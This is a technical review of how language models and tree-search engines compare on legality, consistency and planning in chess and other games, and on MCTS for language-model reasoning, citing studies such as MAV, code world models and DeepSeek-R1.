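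A move chosen with masking can be legal and still make no sense. Masking also hides how often the model would otherwise have chosen an illegal move.

One exact solution is to let the model finish its move without a mask, discard the move if it is illegal, and try again. The legal moves then appear in the right proportions. This takes 2.4 attempts on average in the example, but it can take very long if nearly all of the model's moves are illegal. A better solution is possible in chess. Because a position has few legal moves, a program can calculate the probability of each complete move and then rescale these probabilities so that they sum to 1.

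That is impossible when there are too many valid answers to list, as with computer programs or long structured documents. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for these cases in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They start from the observation that the correct weight for a next token is

P(token | text so far) × c(text so far + token),

where c is the probability that the model, continuing without a mask, would end up with a valid answer. An ordinary mask replaces c with 1 if a valid answer is still possible and 0 if it isn't. In the chess example, c is really 0.10 after "a1" and 0.90 after "g1", which gives weights of 0.06 and 0.36, the correct proportions.

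Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from earlier samples. The estimate starts at 1 for every beginning that could still lead to a valid answer, so the first sample is drawn just as it would be with an ordinary mask. If that sample begins with "a1", where 90% of the probability for the next token is on illegal squares, ASAp lowers its estimate for "a1" to 0.10. For the next sample, the weights are 0.06 for "a1" and 0.40 for "g1", so the rook move's probability falls from 60% to 13%. Once a sample has begun with "g1" as well, both estimates are correct.

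Park and colleagues proved that ASAp's samples approach the model's own distribution over valid answers. In tests on writing code and parsing sentences, ASAp often produced answers with a higher probability under the model than those from ordinary masking. But its estimates can take many samples to become accurate, and a program that draws only one sample gets the same result as with ordinary masking.

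Aligned decoding preserves the model's preferences among valid answers, even if those preferences are bad. It also can't repair the reasoning behind a move. If a reasoning model plans to move a rook through a pawn, a mask on the final answer will force a different move, quite possibly one that was never analyzed in its reasoning.

### Legal moves without a coherent model of the game

Without a mask, a legality rate applies only to positions like those in the test. Tang trained three versions of a small network on pairs of positions and best moves. The version trained only on 13 million puzzle positions chose a legal move in 98.5% of the test positions. The version trained only on about 55,000 positions from games between versions of Stockfish did so in 28.3%, and the one trained on both sets did so in 99.5%. Tang attributes the low figure mainly to the kind of positions in the training data,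 but the puzzle version also trained on more than 200 times as many positions.

A model can also achieve a high rate of legal moves without any knowledge of the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Connect Four to explain why. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. On a very tall board, columns almost never fill up, so a model that picked columns at random would nearly always make legal moves.

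They therefore proposed tests that compare longer continuations. In chess, the openings 1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Nc3 and 1. Nc3 Nf6 2. Nf3 lead to the same position. A model that represents the game coherently should allow the same continuations after both, and their *compression* test checks whether it does. Their *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the model correctly identifies which continuations are legal after one but not the other. Both tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about simple computing machines. Under this theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both.

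Vafa and colleagues first applied the tests to models trained on directions for driving through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models suggested was legal, and they usually found a valid route, but they did poorly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from one model's routes, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over other streets. Detours also made the models less reliable. When the researchers replaced about 1% of one model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

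The results for Othello were more mixed. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. Both were very good at predicting legal next moves, but the championship version did badly on the compression and distinction tests, while the random-game version scored almost perfectly. When the researchers forced some random legal moves into a game, the random-game version kept making legal moves, but the championship version often did not.

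## Can either system guarantee consistent play?

A player can follow every rule and still be inconsistent. It may play different moves in the same position, judge a position to be winning but its mirror image to be lost, or begin an attack and abandon it a move later for no good reason. These failures have different causes, so fixing one does not fix the others.

### Getting the same move twice

A tree search gives the same result each time if it uses one thread, a fixed seed and a fixed number of simulations. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran Leela Chess Zero on one thread and had its network evaluate positions one at a time instead of in groups. The program ran slower but played no worse, and the only remaining variation, from the graphics processor, was negligible. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic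 Testing of Chess Engines*, got exactly the same evaluations each time they ran Stockfish on a single thread. Their evaluations differed slightly from those in an earlier study, probably because that study used a different build of Stockfish on a different type of computer.

Greedy decoding needs no random numbers either, yet a language model on a shared server can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run, after which 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as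 "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds their sum to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model's logits come from long sums, so the order of the additions changes them slightly. When the top two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny change can swap their order, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

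The order of additions in one user's request to a language model depends on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch. In a large batch, each processor core can work out whole sums for separate requests. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. Another common explanation for the changing order is that parallel threads finish at unpredictable times, as they do in a multithreaded tree search. Thinking Machines rejects this for language models, because the calculations that normally generate text add their numbers in the same order whenever the workload is the same.

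Thinking Machines fixed this by using the same order for every batch size, after which all 1,000 texts were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time to generate 1,000 short texts from 26 seconds to 42. People who run their own models can accept the slowdown, but users of a commercial chatbot usually don't have that choice.

A model that answers immediately with a chess move generates only a few tokens, so it has fewer chances to encounter a near-tie than a model that first writes thousands of tokens of reasoning. Different reasoning traces can still end in the same move, so we can't tell from the 80 texts how often a chess move would change.

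### Contradictions in Leela

Many chess positions have equivalents that must have the same value. If you flip the board top to bottom, exchange the colors of all the pieces and switch the side to move, White's prospects become Black's. If neither side can castle any more, you can also flip the board left to right, and if there are also no pawns, you can rotate it. Comparing an evaluator's answers for equivalent positions is a form of *metamorphic testing*, which checks the relation between two outputs when the correct value of each is unknown. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong.

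Fluri and colleagues used Leela with 400 simulations per position, which is enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations run from −1 to +1. Besides twins, they compared positions before and after a forced move (the only legal one) and before and after Leela's recommended move. Neither move should change the evaluation much.

| Comparison | Positions | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
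| Colors swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Before and after a forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Before and after Leela's best move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

The last row uses artificial positions without pawns and counts the largest difference among several versions of each board, which gives more chances to find a contradiction. Leela probably does so well with swapped colors because AlphaZero-style networks encode the board from the perspective of the player to move, which makes the two inputs nearly identical.

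Large contradictions were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

More search made Leela more consistent. These are the results for its recommended moves:

| Simulations | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
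| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Going from 400 simulations to 3,200 took eight times as much work and reduced the contradictions by a factor of three to seven. The improvement was steady, but nothing in the table suggests that contradictions would stop at some higher number of simulations.

Low rates in ordinary games are also weak evidence of what a determined opponent could find. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising positions, to search for pawnless boards that Leela evaluated differently after a 180-degree rotation. With 1,600 simulations, Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.5 on 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards the algorithm examined, compared with 0.05% of random boards.

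### Why mirrored boards confuse Stockfish

Stockfish, which uses alpha-beta search, also gives inconsistent evaluations. Martin and colleagues show a position from a Magnus Carlsen game that Stockfish scored at +0.66 pawns, a slight advantage for White. With the colors swapped, the score should have been −0.66, but at a depth of 20 half-moves it was −2.17, a decisive advantage for Black.

The researchers traced most of these differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. A plain alpha-beta search returns the same value whatever the order, but Stockfish takes shortcuts that search some moves less thoroughly than others, and the order affects which moves those are. Mirroring the board changes the order. When the researchers altered the code so that both boards produced matching lists, most of the differences disappeared. They regard the effect as a normal property of the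 search, not a bug.

In all 200 realistic positions sampled, the two evaluations eventually agreed and stayed in agreement as the search went deeper. The depth required varied, and the evaluations could agree and then diverge before reaching it. But in the earlier study's test set, which included random positions and checkmate problems, increasing the depth from 10 to 15 or 20 did not generally help.

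### Contradictions in language models

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on six language models. In each test, a model received 500 pairs of positions and had to score every position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) from White's point of view. In the first three tests, the paired positions differed by a color swap, a left-right mirror or a 180-degree rotation of a board without pawns. For these tests, the researchers kept only pairs that Stockfish scored nearly alike. In another test, the model received the same position once as a FEN and once in words, with each piece and its square listed.

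The table gives the average gap, in centipawns, between the two scores. The last column gives the share of pairs across these three tests with a gap above 300, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

| Model | Colors swapped | Mirrored | FEN or words | Gap over 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 199 | 196 | 62 | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 254 | 235 | 121 | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 368 | 95 | 36 | 16.5% |
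| GPT-5.1 | 217 | 181 | 48 | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 777 | 747 | 261 | 39.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 786 | 517 | 476 | 40.9% |

These figures leave out pairs in which the model declined to score a position, the request failed or a score was so high that it meant a forced checkmate. Leaving them out makes some models look more consistent than they are. Kimi has the smallest average gap on mirrored boards, but 109 of its 500 pairs lack two scores. Across all 500, it kept the gap within 300 centipawns in 71.0% of pairs, compared with 76.0% for DeepSeek and 73.2% for GPT-5.1.

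Every model failed the half-turn test. Grok did best, scoring 10.6% of the pairs within 300 centipawns, while DeepSeek scored 1.6% within that range. The average gaps can't be used to rank the models because DeepSeek's was calculated from 32 pairs and GPT-5.1's from 366.

Across the six models, 1,367 rotated positions were refused a score, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In 818 cases the model's stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each color. The models had apparently misread the FEN. A half turn usually puts White's king near the top of the board, where Black's king normally is in game records, so the string is unusual. But the positions were already unusual before rotation because the researchers had deleted all the pawns, and in 223 of the pairs the original allowed castling and the rotated version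 didn't.

The models also had to reject 500 illegal positions, such as boards with two white kings or a white pawn on the first rank. Gemini rejected 96.0% of them and GPT-5.1 90.0%, but DeepSeek rejected only 44.2% and scored the other 279. These models also often rejected legal positions, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that a model knows the rules. A rules engine would correctly separate the legal and illegal positions.

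Hu and colleagues asked for each score only once, so the server effects described above could explain some of the gaps, but probably not most of them. When Fluri and colleagues asked older GPT models to forecast events, they compared rewording a question with repeating it unchanged, and random variation accounted for less than 20% of the large contradictions. All but one of the six chess models answered without a reasoning trace, so models that reason at length might do better.

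The language models look far less consistent than Leela, but the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. A gap of 300 centipawns matters a lot in an even position but very little when one side is a queen ahead. Leela's tests with swapped colors also used positions from master games, while the language models' swapped and mirrored boards came from random play.

Language models also perform differently depending on whether the same chess position is presented as text or as a picture. Two other benchmarks, cited in *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), both found this consistently.

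### Building equality into the program

Code outside the network can enforce some of these equalities. In the four-counter Nim game, First can take one counter and Second two, or First can take two and Second one. Both leave one counter with First to move. The tree at the beginning lists this position twice, and a basic MCTS program would keep two records of it, with different visit counts and possibly different averages. A *transposition table* stores records by position instead of by route, so both routes lead to the same record.

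Strictly speaking, the repetition rule in chess requires a program to store the whole history with each position, but then most move sequences that lead to the same position couldn't share a record. Programs often leave the history out and accept occasional mistakes about draws.

A language model that reads a move list has nothing like this table, and the championship version of Othello-GPT often treated the same position differently depending on the moves that led to it. Writing the position as a FEN solves the problem whenever both routes produce the same FEN, because the model then receives the same prompt.

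For mirrored boards, a program can average over the twins. Let V(s) be the score of a position from White's point of view and s′ the position with colors swapped. The program then uses

(V(s) − V(s′)) / 2.

If a model scores a position at +150 and its twin at −50, the averaged scores are +100 and −100, which are exact opposites, as they should be. Averaging needs two evaluations per position, or eight to cover all the versions of a Go board. AlphaGo Zero picks one of the eight at random, which does not make any two evaluations equal. Converting every position to one standard version, such as the one with White to move, and then converting the chosen move back is also exact and takes less computation.

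Equal evaluations of single positions don't guarantee equal searches. The search must also list moves and break ties in a matching order on both boards, or it can have the same problem as Stockfish.

### Coherent answers can be wrong

Evaluations can be consistent but inaccurate. The averaged scores of +100 and −100 could both be badly wrong, and an evaluator that returns 0 for every position is repeatable and passes every symmetry test but is useless for choosing a move. Equivalent positions have the same minimax value, so contradictory scores for them always prove that at least one is wrong.

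Correct play doesn't have to be repeatable either. A Nim player who faces three counters loses to perfect play whichever move they make, so even a perfect player could choose between the two moves at random.

Programs of equal strength can differ in how consistently they evaluate positions. Fluri and colleagues compared Stockfish's modern neural evaluation with its older handwritten one, giving each enough search to match Leela's strength. The neural version needed about 81,000 positions per move and the handwritten one about 4.1 million. Swapping the colors changed the neural version's evaluation by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions, and the handwritten version's in only 1.4%. The extra search seems to explain most of this difference, since the handwritten version was no more consistent than the neural one when it also searched only 81,000 positions.

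### Sticking to a plan

After a tree search has chosen a move and the opponent has replied, the program can keep the part of the tree below the new position. If 700 of its 1,000 simulations went through the move it played, and 400 of those went through the opponent's reply, the next search starts with 400 visits instead of none. AlphaGo Zero reuses its tree this way.

The saved visits favor the move the program had expected to play next, but don't guarantee that the program will choose it. Suppose that move received 300 of the 400 saved visits and an alternative received 60. With 200 new simulations, the expected move is certain to stay ahead of that alternative, which can reach at most 260 visits. With 1,000 new simulations, the alternative can easily overtake it. Reuse also makes the choice depend on how the game reached the position, so a program that starts with an empty tree may play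 a different move.

Extending a search can reverse its choice of move more than once. In *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, the Lichess blogger jomega describes a position in which Stockfish 14 chose a queen move at depth 15, rejected it at depth 22 and chose it again at depth 24.

The best move in chess depends on the position, not on the player's earlier plan, so changing plans is not necessarily a fault. Kolasani and colleagues gave a similar reason for withholding the earlier moves from the models in LLM CHESS. Changing plans becomes a fault when a player keeps switching between good plans and finishes none, as Ruoss and colleagues' network did in won positions.

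A language model can write out a plan, but it keeps no memory between calls, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The plan lasts only if a program includes it in the next prompt, and even then the model may not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether models follow their declared plans. An evaluator splits the plan into steps and checks which ones the model completed, ignoring whether the plan was good or the task succeeded. If the model openly revises its plan, the evaluator uses the new version from then on.

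Even within a single answer, a model can work out what to do and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small open model, on a slot-machine problem with buttons. They asked it to write out the UCB rule, calculate each button's score and act on the result. Its calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. But when the calculation was right, the model pressed the button with the highest score only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button among those it had already tried. In a tree search, by contrast, the code always acts on the scores it calculates.

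Similar cases occur in games. Dionisopoulos and colleagues describe a model that discussed moving its king to f2 and activating its rooks, then chose b2b3, a move it had not mentioned. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to trap a cat by placing walls. The agent's notes contained sound advice about sealing exits early, but it blocked one exit only when the cat was one step away. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

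A model can also stick to a plan for too long. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examines a puzzle game in which the player steps on tiles to change a key's color and direction until the key matches the goal. In all four of its games, a language model identified the color tile when it first appeared. In three of them, it still walked to the goal with the wrong color and lost a life. It then attributed the lost life to a faulty position function, a teleport or moving walls, and pursued these explanations for five to nine replies without changing its plan.

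In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to solve puzzles one move at a time, with a list of the valid moves and a reminder of their previous move. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%. Part of the difficulty may be that a reminder of one move isn't enough to recognize a longer loop. Perfect repeatability would make this worse, because a player that sees only the current position and always makes the same move from it can never leave a loop.

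## What happens when a language model is combined with tree search?

AlphaZero's search uses a policy, a value function and a rules engine. A language model can supply any of these. DeepMind researchers trained one model to supply all three, then trained a version of it to write out the search as well. Other researchers have a language model write the rules engine as code before the game, and an ordinary search program then plays.

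### One model for the rules and the values

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model called MAV (multi-action-value). It has 2.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Google's Gemini models, but its training text contained only chess, Chess960, Connect Four and the board game Hex, so it can't hold a conversation. The chess data covered 3.1 billion positions and included Stockfish's values for 54.3 billion moves.

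MAV's prompt contains a position and a move. In a single reply, MAV writes the position after the move, the legal moves from that position with a value for each, and the best move. If the game is over, it writes the result instead. Unlike the searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues, MAV needs no outside code to list the moves. It also finishes won games without Stockfish's help, because it learned to output the move Stockfish ranks best.

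The values are winning chances, calculated from Stockfish's scores. A lead of one pawn becomes 59% and a lead of three pawns 75%. The researchers divided the scale into 64 ranges and gave each range its own token, so MAV predicts a probability for each range when it evaluates a move. Greedy decoding would keep only the most likely range, so it would not distinguish between two moves that most probably belong near 50%, even if one also had a fair chance of belonging near 90%. Averaging over all 64 ranges takes that chance into account. Without search, MAV's rating was 2923 with averaging and 2875 with greedy decoding.

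### External search, step by step

The search program is ordinary code that follows AlphaZero's method, but it asks MAV for everything it would normally get from a rules engine:

1. MAV lists the legal moves in the current position and their values.
2. The program turns the values into priors. It divides 95% of the probability among the five best moves, using softmax with a temperature of 0.1, and spreads the other 5% evenly over all the legal moves. Among the top five, a move with a winning chance of 60% gets about 2.7 times the softmax share of a move with 50%. If there are 30 legal moves, each one outside the top five gets a prior of about 0.17%.
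3. Each simulation goes down the tree by the PUCT rule until it reaches a move that the search has not tried.
4. The program sends MAV the position before that move and the move itself. MAV writes the new position, its legal moves and their values.
5. The program backs up the highest of those values, since the player to move would choose that move.
6. After the last simulation, the program plays the most visited move.

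MAV is slow, so the program runs 16 simulations at once. To stop them from all following the same path, it temporarily raises the visit counts of moves that unfinished simulations have gone through.

MAV's replies sometimes break the required format. Ordinary code parses each reply, and if parsing fails, the program gives that node a value of minus infinity so that the search avoids it from then on. This check covers only the reply's format. Suppose a rook captures a pawn, and MAV writes a board with the rook on its new square and another rook still on the old one. Every square has a valid symbol, so the program accepts the board and goes on to analyze a position that can't arise in the game. Detecting the extra rook would require a rules engine to apply the move.

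The list of moves at the root also comes from MAV, so the player is not legal by construction. Even MuZero gets that list from the real rules. MAV's error rates in chess are low, though:

| | Puzzle positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|
| Best move was legal | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Listed moves that were legal | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Legal moves that MAV listed | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| New position was correct | 100.0% | 99.6% |

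If accuracy is 99.6% per move and errors are independent, a line ten half-moves deep would end in the correct position 96% of the time. The random boards have combinations of pieces that never occur in normal games. Accuracy should be higher in real games, because their positions look more like the training data. A wrong position deep in the tree affects only one branch, while an illegal move at the root could lose the game.

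### How much the search adds

Schultz and colleagues ran a tournament of 14,689 chess games. These are some of the ratings:

| Player | Chess rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, highest level | 3474 |
| MAV, 2,000 simulations | 3209 |
| MAV, 500 simulations | 3131 |
| MAV, 100 simulations | 2988 |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2926 |
| MAV, no search | 2923 |
| MCTS with random playouts, 100 simulations | 805 |

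The researchers calculated ratings within the tournament, then used Stockfish's published blitz ratings to convert them to a familiar scale. They warn that the converted ratings are inaccurate for the versions that search, because those are far too slow for blitz. These versions averaged 40 seconds per move with 100 simulations and 12 minutes with 2,000, while Stockfish had two seconds. So a rating of 3209 doesn't mean that the program would beat a grandmaster at blitz.

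The comparison between versions of MAV depends less on the conversion. MAV with 2,000 simulations was 340 points stronger than MAV without search on the tournament's own scale, and 286 points stronger on the converted scale. At those differences, the version with search would be expected to score 84% to 88% against the version without it.

In chess, MCTS with random playouts and no policy was rated nearly 2,200 points lower than MAV when both ran 100 simulations. Almost all of MAV's strength in chess came from the model's judgment, and search improved on it. In Connect Four, MAV without search was rated only 98 points higher than MCTS with random playouts, and adding 100 simulations gained another 244. For Hex, the researchers used a real rules engine because MAV had not been trained enough in tracking Hex positions.

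### Writing the tree as text

For internal search, the researchers trained MAV further on search trees written out as text. The prompt sets the depth of the tree and the number of moves to examine at each position. The model evaluates the current position, writes the position after each of its best moves, evaluates those, and passes the values back by minimax before choosing a move. It does all of this in one reply, without an outside program. In one example, MAV first rated a move to d6 highest. After following its top three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

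The trees had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions, and the model played better when the prompt asked for larger trees. The largest trees tested had four moves per position and a depth of two, which adds at most 20 positions to the current one. The improvement suggests that the model uses the trees it writes, unlike the models that Chen and colleagues studied in four-in-a-row. Those models had not trained on text in which the final choice always follows from the values in the tree.

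The ratings for internal search leave out the end of the game. The training trees did not favor the quickest win, and the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. The researchers therefore stopped each game once one side was ahead by the equivalent of 12 pawns.

External search computes the backup step in code, so that step is always correct even if the positions are not. In internal search, the model generates the backup as text too, and nothing checks it.

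### Having the model write the rules engine

In the opposite arrangement, the language model does its work before the game starts. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of a game's rules and records of five games. Gemini wrote a rules engine for the game in Python, and MCTS then used this engine to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each.

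First drafts of the program often contain mistakes, so the researchers turned every move in the sample games into automatic tests. A test might check that the program produces the same next position as the real game. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and rewrote the code. The system kept several versions of the program and usually revised one that passed many tests or had gone through few revisions. It stopped when a version passed every test or after 500 calls to Gemini.

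For five games without hidden information, this took between 2 and 17 calls on average. The finished programs were then tested on 10,000 new moves. They made no errors in four of the games, and were right 99.93% of the time in backgammon. The researchers also had Gemini play against the search program by choosing its own moves, without a list of the legal ones. The search program played 200 games of each kind:

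| Game | Wins for the search program | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 |
| Generalized chess (a new game) | 200 | 189 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (a new game) | 182 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (the rest were draws) | 0 |

The backgammon and chess results mainly show that Gemini couldn't keep to the rules without a list of legal moves. The Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe results are better evidence that the search program chose stronger moves.

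The search can choose only from the moves its own code lists, so its moves are guaranteed to be legal only if that code is right. In gin rummy, a card game with a complicated scoring phase, the code was still wrong on about a quarter of the test moves after 500 calls. With this faulty code, the program forfeited 94% of its games against an opponent that searched with the real rules. It still did well against Gemini, which forfeited nearly every game.

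In backgammon, the program lost 92% of games when it moved first and 93% when it moved second against an opponent that searched with the real rules. This conflicts with the researchers' statement that the two were about equally strong in every game without hidden information. The code got only 0.07% of moves wrong. Those moves may have been important, but the results don't establish that they caused the losses.

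### Rules that the tests miss

Aguilar Martín (2026) studied this problem in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, using a small chess-like game on a 5 by 5 board. If a game lasts 100 half-moves, the player with more material wins. This rule decides about half of games between competent players but only 2.5% of random games.

Aguilar Martín left the rule out of the description and had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs, testing each on about 40 random games. Nine passed every test. Their samples contained no games decided by the missing rule, and every program whose sample did contain one failed. The nine programs scored 34.5% against an opponent that searched with the complete rules. Some of that deficit may come from other faults in the code, but a handwritten program that lacked only this rule still scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for one with the full rules.

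If a rule affects a share r of random games, the chance that N of them all miss it is

(1 − r)ᴺ.

For r = 2.5%, the chance that a rule goes undetected is about 36% with 40 games and less than 1% with 200. But a rule that matters in only one random game in a thousand would go undetected in 200 games 82% of the time. A rule about which moves are legal, such as the ban on castling through an attacked square, can also be missed this way. The models didn't work out the missing rule even with added examples, so the description has to be complete.

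Checking every position is the only way to be sure the code is correct, and it is practical only for tiny games. Aguilar Martín did it for a tic-tac-toe program, which handled all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 moves correctly. For larger games, it helps to include test games played by a strong player, who reaches positions that random players don't. In a game designed to fool the tests, faulty code passed tests on 2,000 random games and then lost every real game. Replacing one random game with one played by a trusted search program exposed the fault.

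All these tests need the real game to compare against. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, wanted to test code for new games that have no engine. They confirm that the code runs, then play 100 random games to check, for example, that the same move always has the same effect and that an unfinished game always has a legal move. A chess program in which knights moved like bishops could pass both checks. A stronger language model therefore also uses the rules to write roughly five sample games, which the code has to reproduce. If that model misreads a rule, the test will be wrong too.

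A language model can also write only the code that checks whether a move is legal and still choose the moves itself. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Kaggle Game Arena chess competition. They had the model write a checker for each of 145 text games and revise it whenever the real game rejected a move. The finished checkers allowed no illegal moves in test runs of about 10,000 moves per game, though if errors were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%. With its checkers and no tree search, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of its games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38%.

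### Tree search over text

Mathematics problems and most other tasks for language models have no board, but a program can build a tree of partial answers. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes the usual form of this search. Each node holds the text so far, and the language model writes several possible next steps. A reward model, a network trained to judge reasoning, scores these steps, and the search passes the scores back up the tree as it would in a game.

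The best-known early method is Tree of Thoughts, from 2023. The language model proposes short steps, or "thoughts", and rates how promising they are, while an outside program chooses which to extend. According to *TSLM* (2026), this program searches either level by level or one line at a time. AlphaZero-like decoding, also from 2023, replaces the model's ratings with a trained value function.

Any text can follow any other, so these searches have no illegal moves, but they also have no rules engine to determine who won. MAV learned its values from billions of Stockfish evaluations, and nothing comparable exists for ordinary text. Schultz and colleagues call the design of good value functions for general conversation an open question. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends tree search only when the reward model is at least 90% accurate. *Know Thy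 Reasoner* (2026) notes that attempts to get larger gains from MCTS usually rely on reward models trained to evaluate every step.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned it

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to use MCTS the way AlphaZero does, to produce better answers and then train on them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why this did not work at scale.

One reason was the number of possible continuations. Four half-moves of chess lead to about 1.5 million positions, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible two-token continuations of a text. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try at each node, but this could leave the model stuck on answers that were better only than close alternatives.

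The other reason was that DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model, which guides every step of the search, to judge partial answers accurately. Without an accurate value model, the company couldn't reproduce AlphaZero's cycle of better networks and better searches. Instead, it trained R1 by sampling complete answers and rewarding the correct ones.

DeepSeek's researchers found that MCTS could improve answers when they already had a trained value model. Their negative result is about repeated training on the model's own searches, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that this result comes from an early stage of the project.

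Larger steps make the tree easier to search. In *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses MCTS during training, each node adds 256 tokens, so an answer of 16,384 tokens is at most 64 steps deep. Shorter and longer steps both worked less well.

### Newer results

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, compared training with and without tree search on two small models. These are the average percentages of correct answers on five sets of competition mathematics problems:

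| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, sampling | Qwen2.5-7B, MCTS | Qwen3-4B, sampling | Qwen3-4B, MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 10.0 | 12.4 | 30.5 | 27.4 |
| Then rewards for sampled answers | 21.6 | 27.5 | 52.0 | 59.7 |
| Then rewards with standard MCTS | 22.3 | 27.8 | 53.3 | 62.1 |

Using standard MCTS in training improved the sampled answers by only about one point, which fits DeepSeek's experience. Using MCTS to answer the questions improved results by six to nine points after either kind of reward training, but made the weaker version of Qwen3-4B perform worse.

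Much of that gain may come from voting. Without a trained value model, the search scored each finished answer +1 if it matched the most common answer so far and −1 if it didn't, then looked for more answers along the higher-scoring branches. The table compares this search with the average single sample. Bay and Yearick found that a plain majority vote can also beat the average sample by a wide margin, so a fair test would compare the tree search with a vote that used the same amount of computation. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Lakshmanan, You and colleagues (2026) call for a standard way of reporting computation so that readers can make such comparisons.

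Zhang and colleagues argue that standard MCTS explores text badly because it counts visits to each wording separately. Two branches may solve an equation by the same substitution in different words. After eight visits to one, the search still gives the other a large exploration bonus because that branch has few visits of its own. A chess program can merge repeated positions with a transposition table, but two wordings of an idea rarely match exactly. The researchers proved that, under simplifying assumptions, having m versions of every inferior option eventually makes the search's losses m times as large as with a shared count.

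The program estimates how familiar each passage is. Each time the search visits a passage, the program assigns it a new list of random +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict them from the language model's activations. Because the numbers are random, the best prediction for each position in the list is the average of the numbers assigned there so far. The square of that average is 1 after one visit and has an expected value of 1/n after n visits, so the program can use the network's predictions to estimate n. Similar passages have similar activations, so a visit to one also raises the estimated count for the other.

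With the new counts in both training and answering, accuracy rose to 32.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 66.5% for Qwen3-4B, about five and four points above standard MCTS, respectively. When the same trained model used each method, the search with the new counts also generated 42% and 22% fewer tokens than standard MCTS, respectively. But the sharing between passages was weak, since sixteen extra visits to one branch raised the count of a branch with the same reasoning by only 5.5%. Both models are also far smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and trained for just 100 steps, so it is unclear whether the method would solve DeepSeek's problem at full scale.
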